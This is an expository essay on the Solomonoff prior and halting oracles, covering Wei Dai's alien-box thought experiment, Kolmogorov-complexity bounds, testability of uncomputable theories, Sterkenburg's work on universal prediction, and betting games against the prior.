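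Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people come to believe the aliens and want to buy boxes for their families. An artificial intelligence in charge of preventing interstellar fraud forbids the sales. It uses the Solomonoff prior, so it assigns zero probability to the existence of halting oracles and attributes the sample's perfect record to chance.

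Dai concluded that the prior does not fully capture our intuitive idea of learning from experience, because people would eventually accept such evidence. He added that a prior built on stronger machines would have the same problem with even stronger devices.

### Why no record can raise a zero

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone gives the oracle hypothesis a probability of one in a trillion and otherwise assumes the box is guessing. A guesser gets 60 answers right with probability 2^(−60), about one in 10^18, while an oracle is certain to get them right. After 60 correct answers, the oracle hypothesis is about a million times as probable as guessing. But if the oracle hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero after any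 number of correct answers.

This part of the argument is simple arithmetic, but two claims need examining. The first is that the AI would have to attribute the record to luck, and the second is that a sensible person would eventually believe in the oracle.

### What the zero applies to

The Solomonoff prior gives probability zero to the complete, infinite list of correct halting answers. This alone is not a defect, because every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses also has probability zero.

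Nobody sees an infinite list of answers. At one question an hour, even a million answers would take 114 years. To find out whether the AI would have to attribute the box's correct answers to luck, we should compare the probability that the prior assigns to a finite record of answers with the probability of getting the same record by tossing coins. For a million correct answers, the coin-tossing probability is 2^(−1,000,000).

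### Fifty bits for a million answers

Suppose the scientists number all programs in some computable order and ask about them in that order. The first *n* answers form a string of *n* digits, with 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". If we know the number *k* of these programs that halt, we can work out which ones do, as we saw with Chaitin's number. A program that contains *n* and *k* can therefore print the whole string.

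For a million answers, *n* and *k* each fit into 20 bits, and 9 more bits are enough to encode their lengths. In general, the Kolmogorov complexity of the first *n* answers is at most roughly 2 log₂ *n*, plus a small term for the lengths and a constant for the fixed instructions. This follows from a lemma that Janis Barzdins published in 1968, which applies to every set whose members a program can list.

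The Solomonoff prior gives a string at least about 2^(−K) if its complexity is K. Its total log loss on the box's answers is therefore at most the following, plus a constant that does not depend on *n*:

| Correct answers | Solomonoff prior | Coin tossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 49 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 69 bits | 1,000,000,000 bits |

Every time the prior gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit. Over a million answers, this can happen at most about 50 times, plus the constant. So the prior predicts the box's answers very well even though it contains no hypothesis that the box is an oracle.

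The AI in Dai's story would therefore be wrong to attribute the box's answers to pure chance. By its own prior, a much better explanation is that the box contains a finite computer that stores the right number *k*. This explanation still requires some luck, since the aliens would have to know *k* or find it by accident, but that luck accounts for only 20 bits out of a million.

This calculation depends on the fixed order, because the program must have all *n* questions before it answers any of them. If the scientists make up questions as they go, a different program can use the digits of Chaitin's number. A thousand digits settle every question about programs of up to a thousand bits, in any order. The extra loss is then a little over a thousand bits, even if the box answers billions of questions.

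The AI still differs from someone who believes in the oracle. The bound in the table rises by about 2 bits each time the number of answers doubles, and a loss of 2 bits corresponds to a probability of one in four. After a million correct answers, the AI might therefore give the box only about a one in four chance of answering the next million questions correctly, whereas a believer would be confident about the next billion. The AI also continues to assign a probability of exactly zero to the box never making a mistake.

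### A box with a size limit

A year before Dai's post, the logician Harvey Friedman described a similar device on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. In *Crystal Ball Theory* (Friedman, 2004), "Hyperaliens" have left a crystal ball and a keyboard in the Nevada desert. We type in a Turing machine of at most 100 quadruples (the lines of the machine's table), and the screen shows HALTS or DOES NOT HALT. The aliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers.

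The size limit matters a lot for the Solomonoff prior. Taranovsky (2004) pointed out in *On Hypercomputation*, another post on the list, that a Turing machine can imitate any such limited device. It only needs to have built in which machine within the limit takes longest to halt. That machine's running time, like a Busy Beaver number, gives a cutoff after which any other machine within the limit that is still running will never halt.

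To work out how much information this takes, suppose the machines have two symbols and 50 states, so a full table has 100 lines. Each line either specifies one of four actions (print either symbol, or move left or right) and one of 50 next states, or is missing, in which case the machine halts there. That makes 201 possibilities per line, or less than 8 bits. The slowest halting machine therefore takes less than 800 bits to write down, which is enough to settle the halting question for about 10^230 machines.

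The hypothesis that the crystal ball is always right thus has a positive probability under the Solomonoff prior, at least about 2^(−800) times a constant. A long enough record can raise this tiny probability close to 1. The prior probability is zero only for a box that accepts questions of unlimited length.

This suggests a defence of the prior. Taranovsky noted that there is a strong case against any physical computer with 2^(2^100) bits of memory, so a real box would probably have a size limit too. But the same reasoning implies that no physical computer is a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape, and we still find it useful to describe computers as if their memory were unlimited. The aliens' claim was also about the laws of physics, which could be non-computable even if every box ever built has a size limit.

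### The prior would need an oracle too

The good predictions in the table come from an uncomputable prior. The program that stores *n* and *k* has to wait for the slowest of the *k* halting programs to finish, and this waiting time grows faster than any computable function of *n*. A real AI could only run candidate programs for a limited time, so it might never discover that this one gives the right answers.

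Anyone who could evaluate the prior exactly could solve the halting problem by the same method that worked with the digits of Chaitin's number. Some programs print a given string only after another program halts, so the string's exact probability can be used to show that the other program never halts. An AI that used the exact Solomonoff prior would therefore contain a halting oracle, even though it would assign zero probability to the existence of one.

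Yudkowsky defended the prior on different grounds in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a later exchange with Dai (2009). He said that the prior is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, not to assume that the universe is computable. Those computable ways include the reasoning of a person who believes in oracles, as long as a program could carry out that reasoning. Dai agreed that such a person could not beat the prior in a prediction game, but asked what would happen if people could add uncomputable physics to their own thinking.

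Part of the answer is that a computer can use the box's answers without being able to compute them itself. A simple program can follow the rule "if the box says that a program never halts, don't expect to see it halt". A real AI could test this rule, find that it never fails, and start to rely on the box without holding any view about non-computable physics. It could then approve the sales. But this supports Dai's criticism in one respect, because the AI would rely on the box forever while giving zero probability to the claim that the box is always right.

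### How to check an answer

If we run a program and it halts, we have confirmed the answer "halts" or refuted the answer "never halts". Running a program can't confirm that it never halts, so for that we need a mathematical proof.

The obvious test is to ask the box questions we have already settled. Friedman suggested well-known theorems such as Fermat's last theorem. On the same list, Timothy Chow (2004) objected that the aliens could have monitored our mathematics and stored the answers we can check. Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, called this worry "paranoia" but considered refuting it the big problem. His solution was to choose the test machines at random, so the aliens could not have foreseen them. For example, if the box gave wrong answers to a tenth of the questions in a large pool, it would answer 40 randomly chosen questions all correctly only 1.5% of the time. This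 helps against stored answers, but we can notice a mistake only if we can check the question, so the test gives no direct evidence about questions we cannot check.

Hal Finney (2005), replying to Dai's story, suggested that the box might just be a very good ordinary computer. For many hard problems, known as NP problems, we can quickly check a proposed solution but don't know a fast way to find one. Nobody has proved that there isn't one. If the aliens have such a method, the box would pass many tests that look impossible to us. Finney found this much easier to believe than a true oracle, although he added that a box that solves every problem we give it is probably worth the money anyway.

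Dai replied that we could start with a random solution and build a hard problem around it, such as a travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest route through a set of cities. We would already know the shortest route, and the aliens could not have stored it in advance. But a fast enough ordinary computer would still pass the test.

Another test uses machines that provably halt, but only after an extremely long time, such as the record-holding six-state machines from the Busy Beaver search. A box that just ran each program up to some large time limit would wrongly report that these machines never halt. A box that also searched for proofs could get them right. In general, if we can settle a question by proof, a program could settle it by searching through all possible proofs. So for any set of questions whose answers we can check, some ordinary computer could answer them all.

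### What forty correct answers show

Suppose the box has answered 40 questions correctly and we have checked every answer. A guesser would get all 40 right with probability 2^(−40), so the record favours an oracle over a guesser by about 10^12 to 1. It does not favour an oracle over a finite computer stronger than ours, because both would answer all 40 correctly.

| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of 40 correct answers | After the test |
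|---|---|---|---|
| The box guesses | Almost 1 | 2^(−40) | About 1 in a billion |
| Finite computer stronger than ours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Halting oracle | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The oracle is now a thousand times more probable than it was, but still a thousand times less probable than the finite computer. Another 40 answers of the same kind would barely change these probabilities.

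Harder questions could favor the oracle over the finite computers in the middle row, because those computers vary in strength and a much harder question rules out the weaker ones. Suppose each new round of harder questions halves the probability of the finite computers that remain. After ten rounds, they and the oracle are about equally probable, and after twenty the oracle is about a thousand times as probable. So a person who starts by giving the oracle a small positive probability can reasonably come to believe in it, as Dai assumed. With the Solomonoff prior, all the probability stays with finite computers, however many the tests rule out.

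Ben Goertzel (2005), also replying to Dai, gave a reason to doubt that the probability of finite computers would fall this fast. He argued that a finite mind can have no evidence that separates "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources", and that it should give the two the same probability. He is right about any fixed set of tests, but the testers' resources can grow, and a box that still passes their tests becomes harder to explain as an ordinary computer. His equal-probability standard also counts against the Solomonoff prior, which gives the first possibility zero probability and the second a positive probability.

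### Whether an oracle's answer would count as knowledge

The 2004 mailing-list discussion also covered what we would learn from a box that had passed every test. The logician Martin Davis had suggested in a 1958 textbook that extraterrestrial visitors might one day bring us such a device. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, Davis (2004) said he believed he could write a machine of about 100 quadruples that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. He asked whether anyone would accept the conjecture as proved if the box reported that this machine does not halt. He thought it would be different if the aliens explained how their device works.

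Friedman (2004), in a reply under the same title, claimed that after suitable tests the result would be more convincing than anything we know in science and engineering outside mathematics. He thought understanding the mechanism might add nothing to this certainty. Hazen (2004), in *Tangential Epistemological Comment*, approved of Friedman's quotation marks around the word "proof".

Chow imagined a second group of aliens who call the first group charlatans and offer an ordinary computer 10^100 times more powerful than ours. He saw no real difference between believing one group and believing the other. Friedman answered that the second group should be able to produce a machine on which the crystal ball fails. He added that two devices that passed proper tests would never give conflicting answers, but he had not yet worked out these tests. Since we can check answers only to questions that some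 ordinary computer could also answer, his confidence about the remaining questions must rest on something other than the test results.

A theory of how the box works could give people a reason to trust its answers. Taranovsky thought such a device would more likely come from a physical theory that makes many accurate predictions, some of which involve infinite sets in an essential way. If the theory's experiments also kept giving answers consistent with each other and with known mathematics, he expected people to accept the results much as they accept proofs that only computers have checked. Toby Ord, in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, similarly asked whether doubters would still reject a machine if physics explained how it worked and nobody had found an error in a thousand years.

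A theory of how the box works seems to be the better reason to believe it. We trust a pocket calculator on sums nobody has checked because we know how it works, and a theory of the box could justify the same trust. But the Solomonoff prior cannot represent a theory which implies that the box is always right about questions of every length. It assigns such a theory zero probability, however well the theory's other predictions turn out.

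### Testing a theory whose predictions no program can derive

An earlier post on the list, *Church-Turing hypothesis*, had raised the more basic objection that nobody could ever falsify the claim that a device solves the halting problem. If the box wrongly outputs "never halts", we will eventually see the program stop. But if it wrongly outputs "halts", the program keeps running and we can never be sure of the error.

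Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, had already worked out when such tests are possible. A computer cannot test a theory in the usual way, by deriving its next prediction and comparing it with what we observe, if no program can derive the predictions. Kelly and Schulte asked whether it could still refute the theory with certainty, meaning that it eventually rejects the theory if it is false and never rejects it if it is true, whatever the observations are.

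For a box that answers only yes or no, the objection is correct, and even a much weaker test is impossible. Suppose a program reads the box's answers one by one and outputs a new verdict after each. It may change its verdict, but it must eventually settle on "accept" if all the answers are right, and must not if any are wrong. We could then use the program to compute the right answers. On the correct record, it outputs "accept" every time after some stage. We list all possible records of a given length and cross out those on which it outputs "reject" after that stage. As the length grows, all the records that begin with any given incorrect sequence are eventually crossed out. Otherwise, because each answer can only be yes or no, there would be an infinite record beginning with that sequence on which the program never outputs "reject" after that stage, so it would settle on "accept" for an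 incorrect record. The remaining records therefore eventually agree on each correct answer. But no program can compute these answers, so the test cannot exist.

A one-sided test does exist. The tester runs the programs that the box predicts will halt and tracks the earliest one still running. It outputs "reject" by default, but each time this earliest program stops, it outputs "accept" once and moves on to the next. If it ever detects that a program has stopped after the box predicted it would never halt, it outputs "reject" from then on. The tester therefore eventually outputs "reject" forever if the box is false, but returns to "accept" infinitely often, without ever settling on a verdict, if the box is a true oracle.

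Leshem (2006), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, also argued that no program can decide whether a yes-or-no box is correct, even if the program is allowed to revise its answer. He concluded that if the physical Church-Turing thesis fails, we would have to revise the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that experiments can refute scientific theories.

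But the difficulty disappears if the box gives more informative answers. Kelly and Schulte proved that when each observation can take infinitely many values, a computer can sometimes refute a theory with certainty even though no program can derive its predictions. They attach to each prediction a number that makes it checkable. For the halting problem, we could require the box to output either "never halts" or "halts after exactly *s* steps". If it outputs a number, we run the program for *s* steps and see whether it stops then. If it outputs "never halts", we keep the program running. We will now detect any mistake in finite time, so the claim that the box is an oracle is as falsifiable as any scientific law.

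The box has to deliver the whole number at once. If it prints the number digit by digit, a false box may never finish and so never be refuted, and each observation again has only finitely many possible values. The checks could also take far too long in practice, as they would for the six-state machines. Still, a short program can test the hypothesis that this box is an oracle. This further weakens the argument that a prior should leave out such hypotheses because no program can work with them.

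A Bayesian reasoner faces an extra difficulty, because Bayes' rule requires a hypothesis's probability to drop to zero as soon as the observations contradict it. Suppose a program could calculate the probability that the box with step counts is always right, starting above zero and updating by Bayes' rule. Given a correct record so far, we could find the next correct answer by trying possible answers until one left this probability above zero. That would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. The ordinary tester avoids this difficulty because it can wait for the background programs before it rejects the box.

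Kelly and Schulte constructed a more extreme theory, whose predictions cannot be defined in arithmetic, although a computer can still refute it with certainty. They proved that no Bayesian reasoner whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic will approach the truth about this theory on every possible record. This includes anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior. They add that every Bayesian reasoner gives total probability zero to the records on which it fails. That does not help in Dai's story, because the question there is whether the AI was right to give the oracle's record probability zero.

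## Predicting a source that emits Chaitin's digits

Ruling out non-computable worlds may do surprisingly little harm to a prior's forecasts. Suppose that astronomers find an orb in the solar system that displays a new binary digit every minute. One of them comes to believe that the digits are those of Chaitin's number Ω for a particular universal machine. The Solomonoff prior gives her hypothesis probability zero. But even if she is right, she can't predict most of the digits, because no program can compute them all.

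Mathematicians have established the first 64 digits of Ω for one machine. If the orb emits that Ω, she can predict those digits, while the Solomonoff prior loses about one bit on each. From the 65th digit on, she can do no better than give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.

A cleverer method wouldn't help her for long. A standard technique uses forecasts to compress digits, storing a digit that was given probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. If a forecasting program got 100 bits ahead of coin tossing on the orb's digits, we could use it to store the digits so far in about 100 fewer bits than there are digits. But the shortest program for the first *n* digits of Ω has close to *n* bits, so every forecasting program has a fixed limit on how far it can get ahead of coin tossing, however long the orb runs.

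On these digits, the Solomonoff prior's total log loss also stays within a fixed number of bits of a fair coin's, but its individual forecasts need not converge to one half. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, discusses a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that every version of the prior has some random sequence on which its forecasts do not converge to one half. On such a sequence, the prior's gains and losses relative to the fair coin roughly cancel.

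### What the digits are good for

The believer can still use the digits to forecast other things. The digits determine which programs halt, so she could learn from them, for example, that nobody will ever find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

Now suppose a second orb emits the Ω of a different universal machine, one digit for every two from the first orb. Each orb on its own looks like coin tosses. But each digit of the second Ω is the answer to a halting question, and after a short initial stretch the first orb has always emitted enough digits to settle it. A program can therefore compute the second orb's digits from the first's.

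A predictor using the Solomonoff prior can learn that the match is not a coincidence, even though the prior contains no hypothesis on which the first orb emits Ω. The prior does contain a program that treats the first orb's digits as coin tosses and derives the second's from them. Suppose this program is 500 bits longer than one that treats both orbs as coins. It then starts with 2^(−500) times the shorter program's weight, and its relative weight doubles with each digit of the second orb that it predicts correctly. After 500 such digits the two programs have equal weight, and after 520 the longer program is about a million times as probable.

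This example requires unlimited time, because the wait before the program can use *n* digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of *n*. A real person could use only a few digits. The orb holds the same information as a halting box, but in a form that is much harder to use.

### A bound that holds on every sequence

The prior can predict almost as well as the believer because the log-loss bound that follows from dominance holds for any source. Sterkenburg proves the bound for any mixture of predictors in a few lines.

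A predictor looks at the digits so far and gives a probability for the next one. Let ρ(x) be the product of the probabilities that a predictor ρ gave to the digits of x as they appeared. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the predictor's total log loss on x is −log₂ ρ(x). A mixture ξ that gives the predictors weights w₁, w₂, … assigns x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ρ₁(x) + w₂ρ₂(x) + …

None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢρᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

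−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ρᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's weight. The proof assumes nothing about where x came from, so the bound holds even if the digits are those of Ω or an adversary chooses each one to increase the mixture's loss.

As a small example, suppose a source emits only 1s and we mix two predictors. The first has weight 1/8 and assigns probability 1 to every digit being 1. The second has weight 7/8 and assigns probability 1/2 to each of 0 and 1 at every digit.

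| Digits seen | Coin's total loss (bits) | Mixture's total loss (bits) | Mixture's probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 61% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.09 | 77% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.71 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.99 | 99.7% |

The first predictor loses nothing, and its weight of 1/8 limits the mixture's loss to 3 bits for ever.

If a predictor's shortest program has 1,000 bits, its total log loss can be lower than the Solomonoff prior's by at most about 1,000 bits. Over a million observations, that averages 0.001 bit each, roughly the difference between giving the right digit a probability of 50% and 49.97%.

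The guarantee is much weaker at the start. The prior could lose all 1,000 bits on the first thousand digits, and so do no better than coin tossing while its rival predicts every digit correctly. The number of bits also depends on which universal machine we choose. The bound is for log loss, so it may not hold for other measures of loss, such as money lost in bets.

Sterkenburg points out that the mixture doesn't meet a stronger and more natural guarantee, that its forecasts approach certainty in the correct digits whenever some predictor's do. The guarantee does hold if the predictor's total loss is finite, because the mixture's total loss is then finite too, so its losses on single digits must shrink to zero. But a predictor can approach certainty so slowly that its total loss grows without limit, and then the bound doesn't ensure that the mixture's forecasts approach certainty too.

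### Two meanings of "universal"

Sterkenburg distinguishes two things people could mean when they call the Solomonoff prior universal. The prior is universally reliable if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, whenever the data come from a computable measure. It is universally optimal if it predicts about as well as every computable predictor, whatever the source of the data.

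The same mixture can have both properties because the formula allows more than one interpretation of its components. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Universal Prediction* that a probability measure over sequences gives a forecast for each next digit, and that multiplying these forecasts together recovers the measure. We can therefore treat the components as laws that nature might follow or as competing forecasters. Restricting them to computable ones is a claim about nature in the first case and about forecasting methods in the second.

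If the believer is right about the orb, the true measure assigns probability 1 to the digits of Ω and is not computable. The reliability guarantee then does not apply, but the optimality guarantee still does, so no computable forecaster will ever get more than a fixed number of bits ahead of the prior.

Optimality is also easier to defend than the assumption that nature is computable. Sterkenburg sees little justification for concluding that nature is limited to what people can calculate, but he finds it plausible that any forecasting method we could devise would run on a computer.

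The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried a similar strategy in the 1930s. His method was to expect future frequencies to match past ones. He argued that if the frequency of 1s settles to a limit, this method will find it, and if it never settles, no method can succeed. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels his way along a path with a stick, without knowing whether it leads to safety.

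The second half of that argument is wrong. In a sequence made of blocks that double in length (1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on), the share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but a short program predicts every digit. The Solomonoff prior contains that program, so the prior comes much closer to Reichenbach's goal than his own rule does.

### Hypotheses as ways of reasoning

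In his 2009 exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky defended the prior as a competitor to all computable ways of reasoning, including those that reason about uncomputable things. On this reading, a hypothesis is a procedure for forecasting from past observations and doesn't have to describe a possible world.

The believer has a theory about Ω, reads the first orb, runs some programs and forecasts the second orb. If a program could do all this, her method is one of the prior's hypotheses, and her lead over the prior can't exceed the length of that program. The bound applies even though her theory is about something non-computable, because it only requires her reasoning to be computable.

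The program might be long. If it took a billion bits to describe how she makes forecasts, the bound would allow her to stay up to a billion bits ahead of the prior. With one binary observation a second, she could predict perfectly for more than 30 years while the prior did no better than chance. Much shorter programs would probably match most of her forecasting, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

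Abram Demski replied that some other uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so the description does not single out Solomonoff's distribution. A prior that also contained hypotheses about Ω could have the same guarantee, up to another constant. Yudkowsky's reading explains how the Solomonoff prior can forecast well in a non-computable world, but it gives no reason to prefer that prior to a wider one.

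### No program learns every computable pattern

The prior is optimal relative to all computable predictors, but it is not itself computable. The reason goes back to an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to reduce learning from experience to a formal rule. Sterkenburg writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a universal learning machine, which should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam proved that nothing can meet both conditions.

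Laplace's rule illustrates the argument. After *k* 1s in *n* digits, the rule gives a probability of (*k*+1)/(*n*+2) that the next digit is 1. To defeat it, we always choose the digit to which it gives the lower probability, or 1 if there is a tie.

| Digits so far | Rule's probability for 1 | Digit we choose |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

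The result is 101010…, a very simple pattern. Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every digit, while a program that predicts alternating 1s and 0s loses none.

We could repair the rule by mixing it with the alternating program. But the rule remains computable however many such repairs we make, so the same construction always yields another computable sequence that defeats it.

The Solomonoff prior avoids this problem because no program can compute it. Leonid Levin's version mixes every prior that programs can approximate from below, and is itself one of them. But its forecast that the next digit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and running programs for longer can move this ratio in either direction because the estimates of both numbers rise. If the current estimates are 0.10 and 0.20, the forecast is 50%. If more programs then raise the estimate of M(x) to 0.25 and leave that of M(x1) unchanged,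 the forecast falls to 40%.

Sterkenburg proves that no other program could approximate the forecasts from below either. Suppose one could. We run it on the prior's forecasts after one 1, two 1s, three 1s and so on, until its lower bound on the forecast for another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because the prior learns the sequence 1111…. We print that many 1s followed by a 0, then repeat the search from there. A program can do all this, so the resulting sequence is computable. But the prior gives more than one half to the wrong digit at every 0, so it never learns the sequence, which contradicts its ability to learn every computable sequence.

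Anyone using the prior must therefore stop the approximation at some point and make a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. The same construction, carried out with a halting oracle, also defeats forecasters that use one.

The log-loss bound still holds because it doesn't require anyone to compute the prior. No program's total log loss will ever be lower than the prior's by more than a constant. Solomonoff therefore proposed his prior as a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that this advice excludes no computable predictor. For any such predictor, even Laplace's rule, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on running time that make it count as an approximation.

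He also asks why, if we accept an uncomputable ideal, we shouldn't use the simpler mixture of all computable measures, which would at least give proper probabilities. The two orbs suggest one reason, which is that this mixture leaves out the program that links them. If the first orb displayed a number larger than Ω, that program would run forever without reaching the total it needs, so it defines a semimeasure and not a computable measure.

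### Approximations that never agree

Critics often complain that the Solomonoff prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply to the first complaint that the forecasts of different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, with probability 1 if the source is computable. They reply to the second that we can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot give both replies, because computable approximations need not converge with each other.

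In the earlier example, Laplace's rule and its repaired version are both computable, so both count as approximations to some version of the prior. On the sequence 101010…, Laplace's rule stays close to 50% forever while the repaired rule approaches certainty in each correct digit, so their predictions never converge, however much data they receive.

A defender of the prior could accept only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. Each approximation would then assign probability one to their predictions converging. But Putnam's construction shows that every computable predictor assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, so the accepted approximations would all have to rule out the same computable sequences in advance. This would give up the prior's main attraction, which was that it rules out no computable sequence.

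We could also say that our real probabilities are those of the exact prior and that approximations only estimate them. This keeps the convergence result, but if programs produce all of a person's forecasts and decisions, it is hard to see why an uncomputable prior would count as hers.

Neth's dilemma also affects the case of the two orbs. If each forecast has a computable time limit, the limit will eventually cut off the program that links the orbs. Only the exact prior can keep using the link forever. So the prior's ability to exploit a non-computable source does little to help someone who has to rely on an approximation.

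### Thinking with non-computable physics

Yudkowsky's reading assumes that our reasoning is computable, which is why Dai asked about people who think with uncomputable physics. If the believer had a halting oracle in her head, she could work out every digit of Ω and predict the orb perfectly. The prior would lose about one bit per digit, so her lead over it would grow without limit.

One reply is to treat the oracle as part of the environment. If she announces each forecast before the digit appears, the prior can use the announcements as data. The program "expect whatever she says" is short, and its weight relative to coin tossing doubles with each correct forecast. The prior can thus exploit non-computable thinking much as it exploits the first orb, but only if her forecasts are among the observations.

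Dai considered a similar division. A Bayesian is not supposed to change their prior, but they could build an external device. The person and the device together might then count as a new reasoner with an uncomputable prior.

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg asks whether Paul the octopus was a computable prediction method. During the 2010 World Cup, Paul "predicted" the winners of football matches by moving to one of two marked food containers. The original Church–Turing thesis is about rules that a person could follow step by step, so it doesn't cover Paul. To include forecasting methods that rely on physical processes, we would need some version of the physical Church–Turing thesis.

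The optimality argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing we could use to make forecasts, including our brains, does better than programs. This is a claim about nature, though a weaker one than the claim that everything in nature is computable. But brains are physical, so any discovery that convinced us that physics is non-computable would also weaken our grounds for thinking that brains are limited to computation.

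### Forecasts and beliefs

Even someone with an ordinary brain can believe in a probability that she can't calculate. Dai argued that the log-loss bound holds only if the forecaster "isn't allowed to use noncomputable notation to represent its beliefs". His example was someone who believes the probability that the next digit will be 0 is 1 divided by the hundredth Busy Beaver number.

That particular belief is not a problem for the bound. Any single Busy Beaver number is computable, and a program can find this one by running the record-holding 100-state machine, whose table takes less than 2,000 bits. The mixture contains this program even though nobody knows which machine holds the record.

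The orb is a better example. The believer can say, "The *n*th digit will certainly be the *n*th digit of Ω." If we score this belief as she states it, she never loses, while the prior loses about one bit per digit. If we ask her for the probability that the digit is 1, she has to say one half, and her advantage disappears.

Scoring the number makes sense for forecasting, but people also want to know what the orb is and why the second orb's digits follow from the first's. The believer can explain that both orbs encode which programs halt. The Solomonoff prior gives positive probability to the claim that the second orb's digits will always follow from the first's, because the linking program computes one from the other, but it gives zero probability to the explanation that the first orb emits Ω.

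A defender may reply that a belief is useless if it never improves a forecast. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science hold a similar view about theories in general. But this reply also counts against reading the prior as a set of beliefs about the world. If the programs describe possible worlds, the prior assigns probability 1 to the orb's digits eventually departing from Ω, and that probability stays at 1 however many digits match. If the programs are instead ways of reasoning, the zero means only that no program can predict every digit, and the prior implies nothing about what the orb emits. Someone who uses the log-loss bound to excuse the zero relies on the second reading, so they can't also claim that the prior captures everything we should believe about the orb.

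## Betting games in which a simple rule beats the Solomonoff prior

The log-loss bound limits how much worse the Solomonoff prior can forecast than any program, whatever the source of the data, but not how much money someone can lose by betting on the prior's forecasts. In their 2009 exchange, Dai presented Yudkowsky with two games in which a player who relies on the prior keeps falling further behind a player who always makes the same bet.

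### A source that always contradicts the forecast

In the first game, each player guesses whether the next digit will be 0 or 1, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. The first player works out the Solomonoff prior's probabilities and guesses the more likely digit, while the second player always guesses 0. The source works out the same probabilities and emits the digit the first player didn't guess. No program can do this, so Dai supposed that the source is a being with a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute more than any Turing machine.

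We can't calculate the Solomonoff prior's forecasts, but we can play the game with a small mixture that gives weight 1/2 each to a fair coin and Laplace's rule. If the mixture gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the player who uses it says 0.

| Round | Mixture's probability for 1 | Its guess | Digit emitted | Mixture's correct guesses | Correct guesses of "always 0" | Mixture's total log loss | Coin's total log loss |
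|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 58.3% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.26 | 2 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.26 | 3 |
| 4 | 54.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.38 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5.38 | 5 |
| 6 | 52.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6.46 | 6 |
| 7 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7.46 | 7 |
| 8 | 51.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8.51 | 8 |

After eight rounds the mixture's player has lost $8, while "always 0" has broken even. But the mixture's log loss is only about half a bit higher than the coin's, and because the coin has weight 1/2, the gap can never exceed 1 bit. Laplace's rule alone has no such limit, and after a million digits it would be almost 10 bits behind the coin, with the gap still growing.

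The Solomonoff prior contains the fair coin too, so its total log loss can exceed the coin's by at most some fixed number of bits, C. Suppose that the source emits a digit to which the prior gave probability 1/2 − d. The prior's log loss in that round is

−log₂(1/2 − d) = 1 − log₂(1 − 2d),

which is more than the coin's one bit by at least 2.8d. Adding up all the rounds, the sum of the d's can be at most C/2.8, so they must shrink towards zero and the forecasts must approach one half. If C is 100 bits, for example, the emitted digit can have had a probability of 49% or less in at most about 3,430 rounds, however long the game lasts.

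The player who uses the prior loses every bet, but Dai argued that "always 0" is right infinitely often. If the source eventually emitted only 1s, the prior would come to give 1 the higher probability, and the source would then have to emit a 0. In fact, "always 0" wins about half its bets in the long run. The prior's log loss is at least one bit per round, and no program's log loss can be lower than the prior's by more than a constant. No program can therefore get more than a constant ahead of coin tossing, which loses one bit per round. If 51% of the digits were 0s, a program that always gave 0 a probability of 51% would get ahead without limit.

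### How the rules of the bet matter

A player using the same forecasts loses much less if they can choose how much to stake. One standard method is to bet a share of one's money equal to the difference between the two probabilities. In round 2 of the table, that is 7/12 − 5/12, or one sixth. Each round then multiplies the player's money by twice the forecast probability of the digit that appeared. Someone who started with $100 would have $70.32 after eight rounds and would never fall below $50, because the mixture's total log loss never exceeds the coin's by more than 1 bit.

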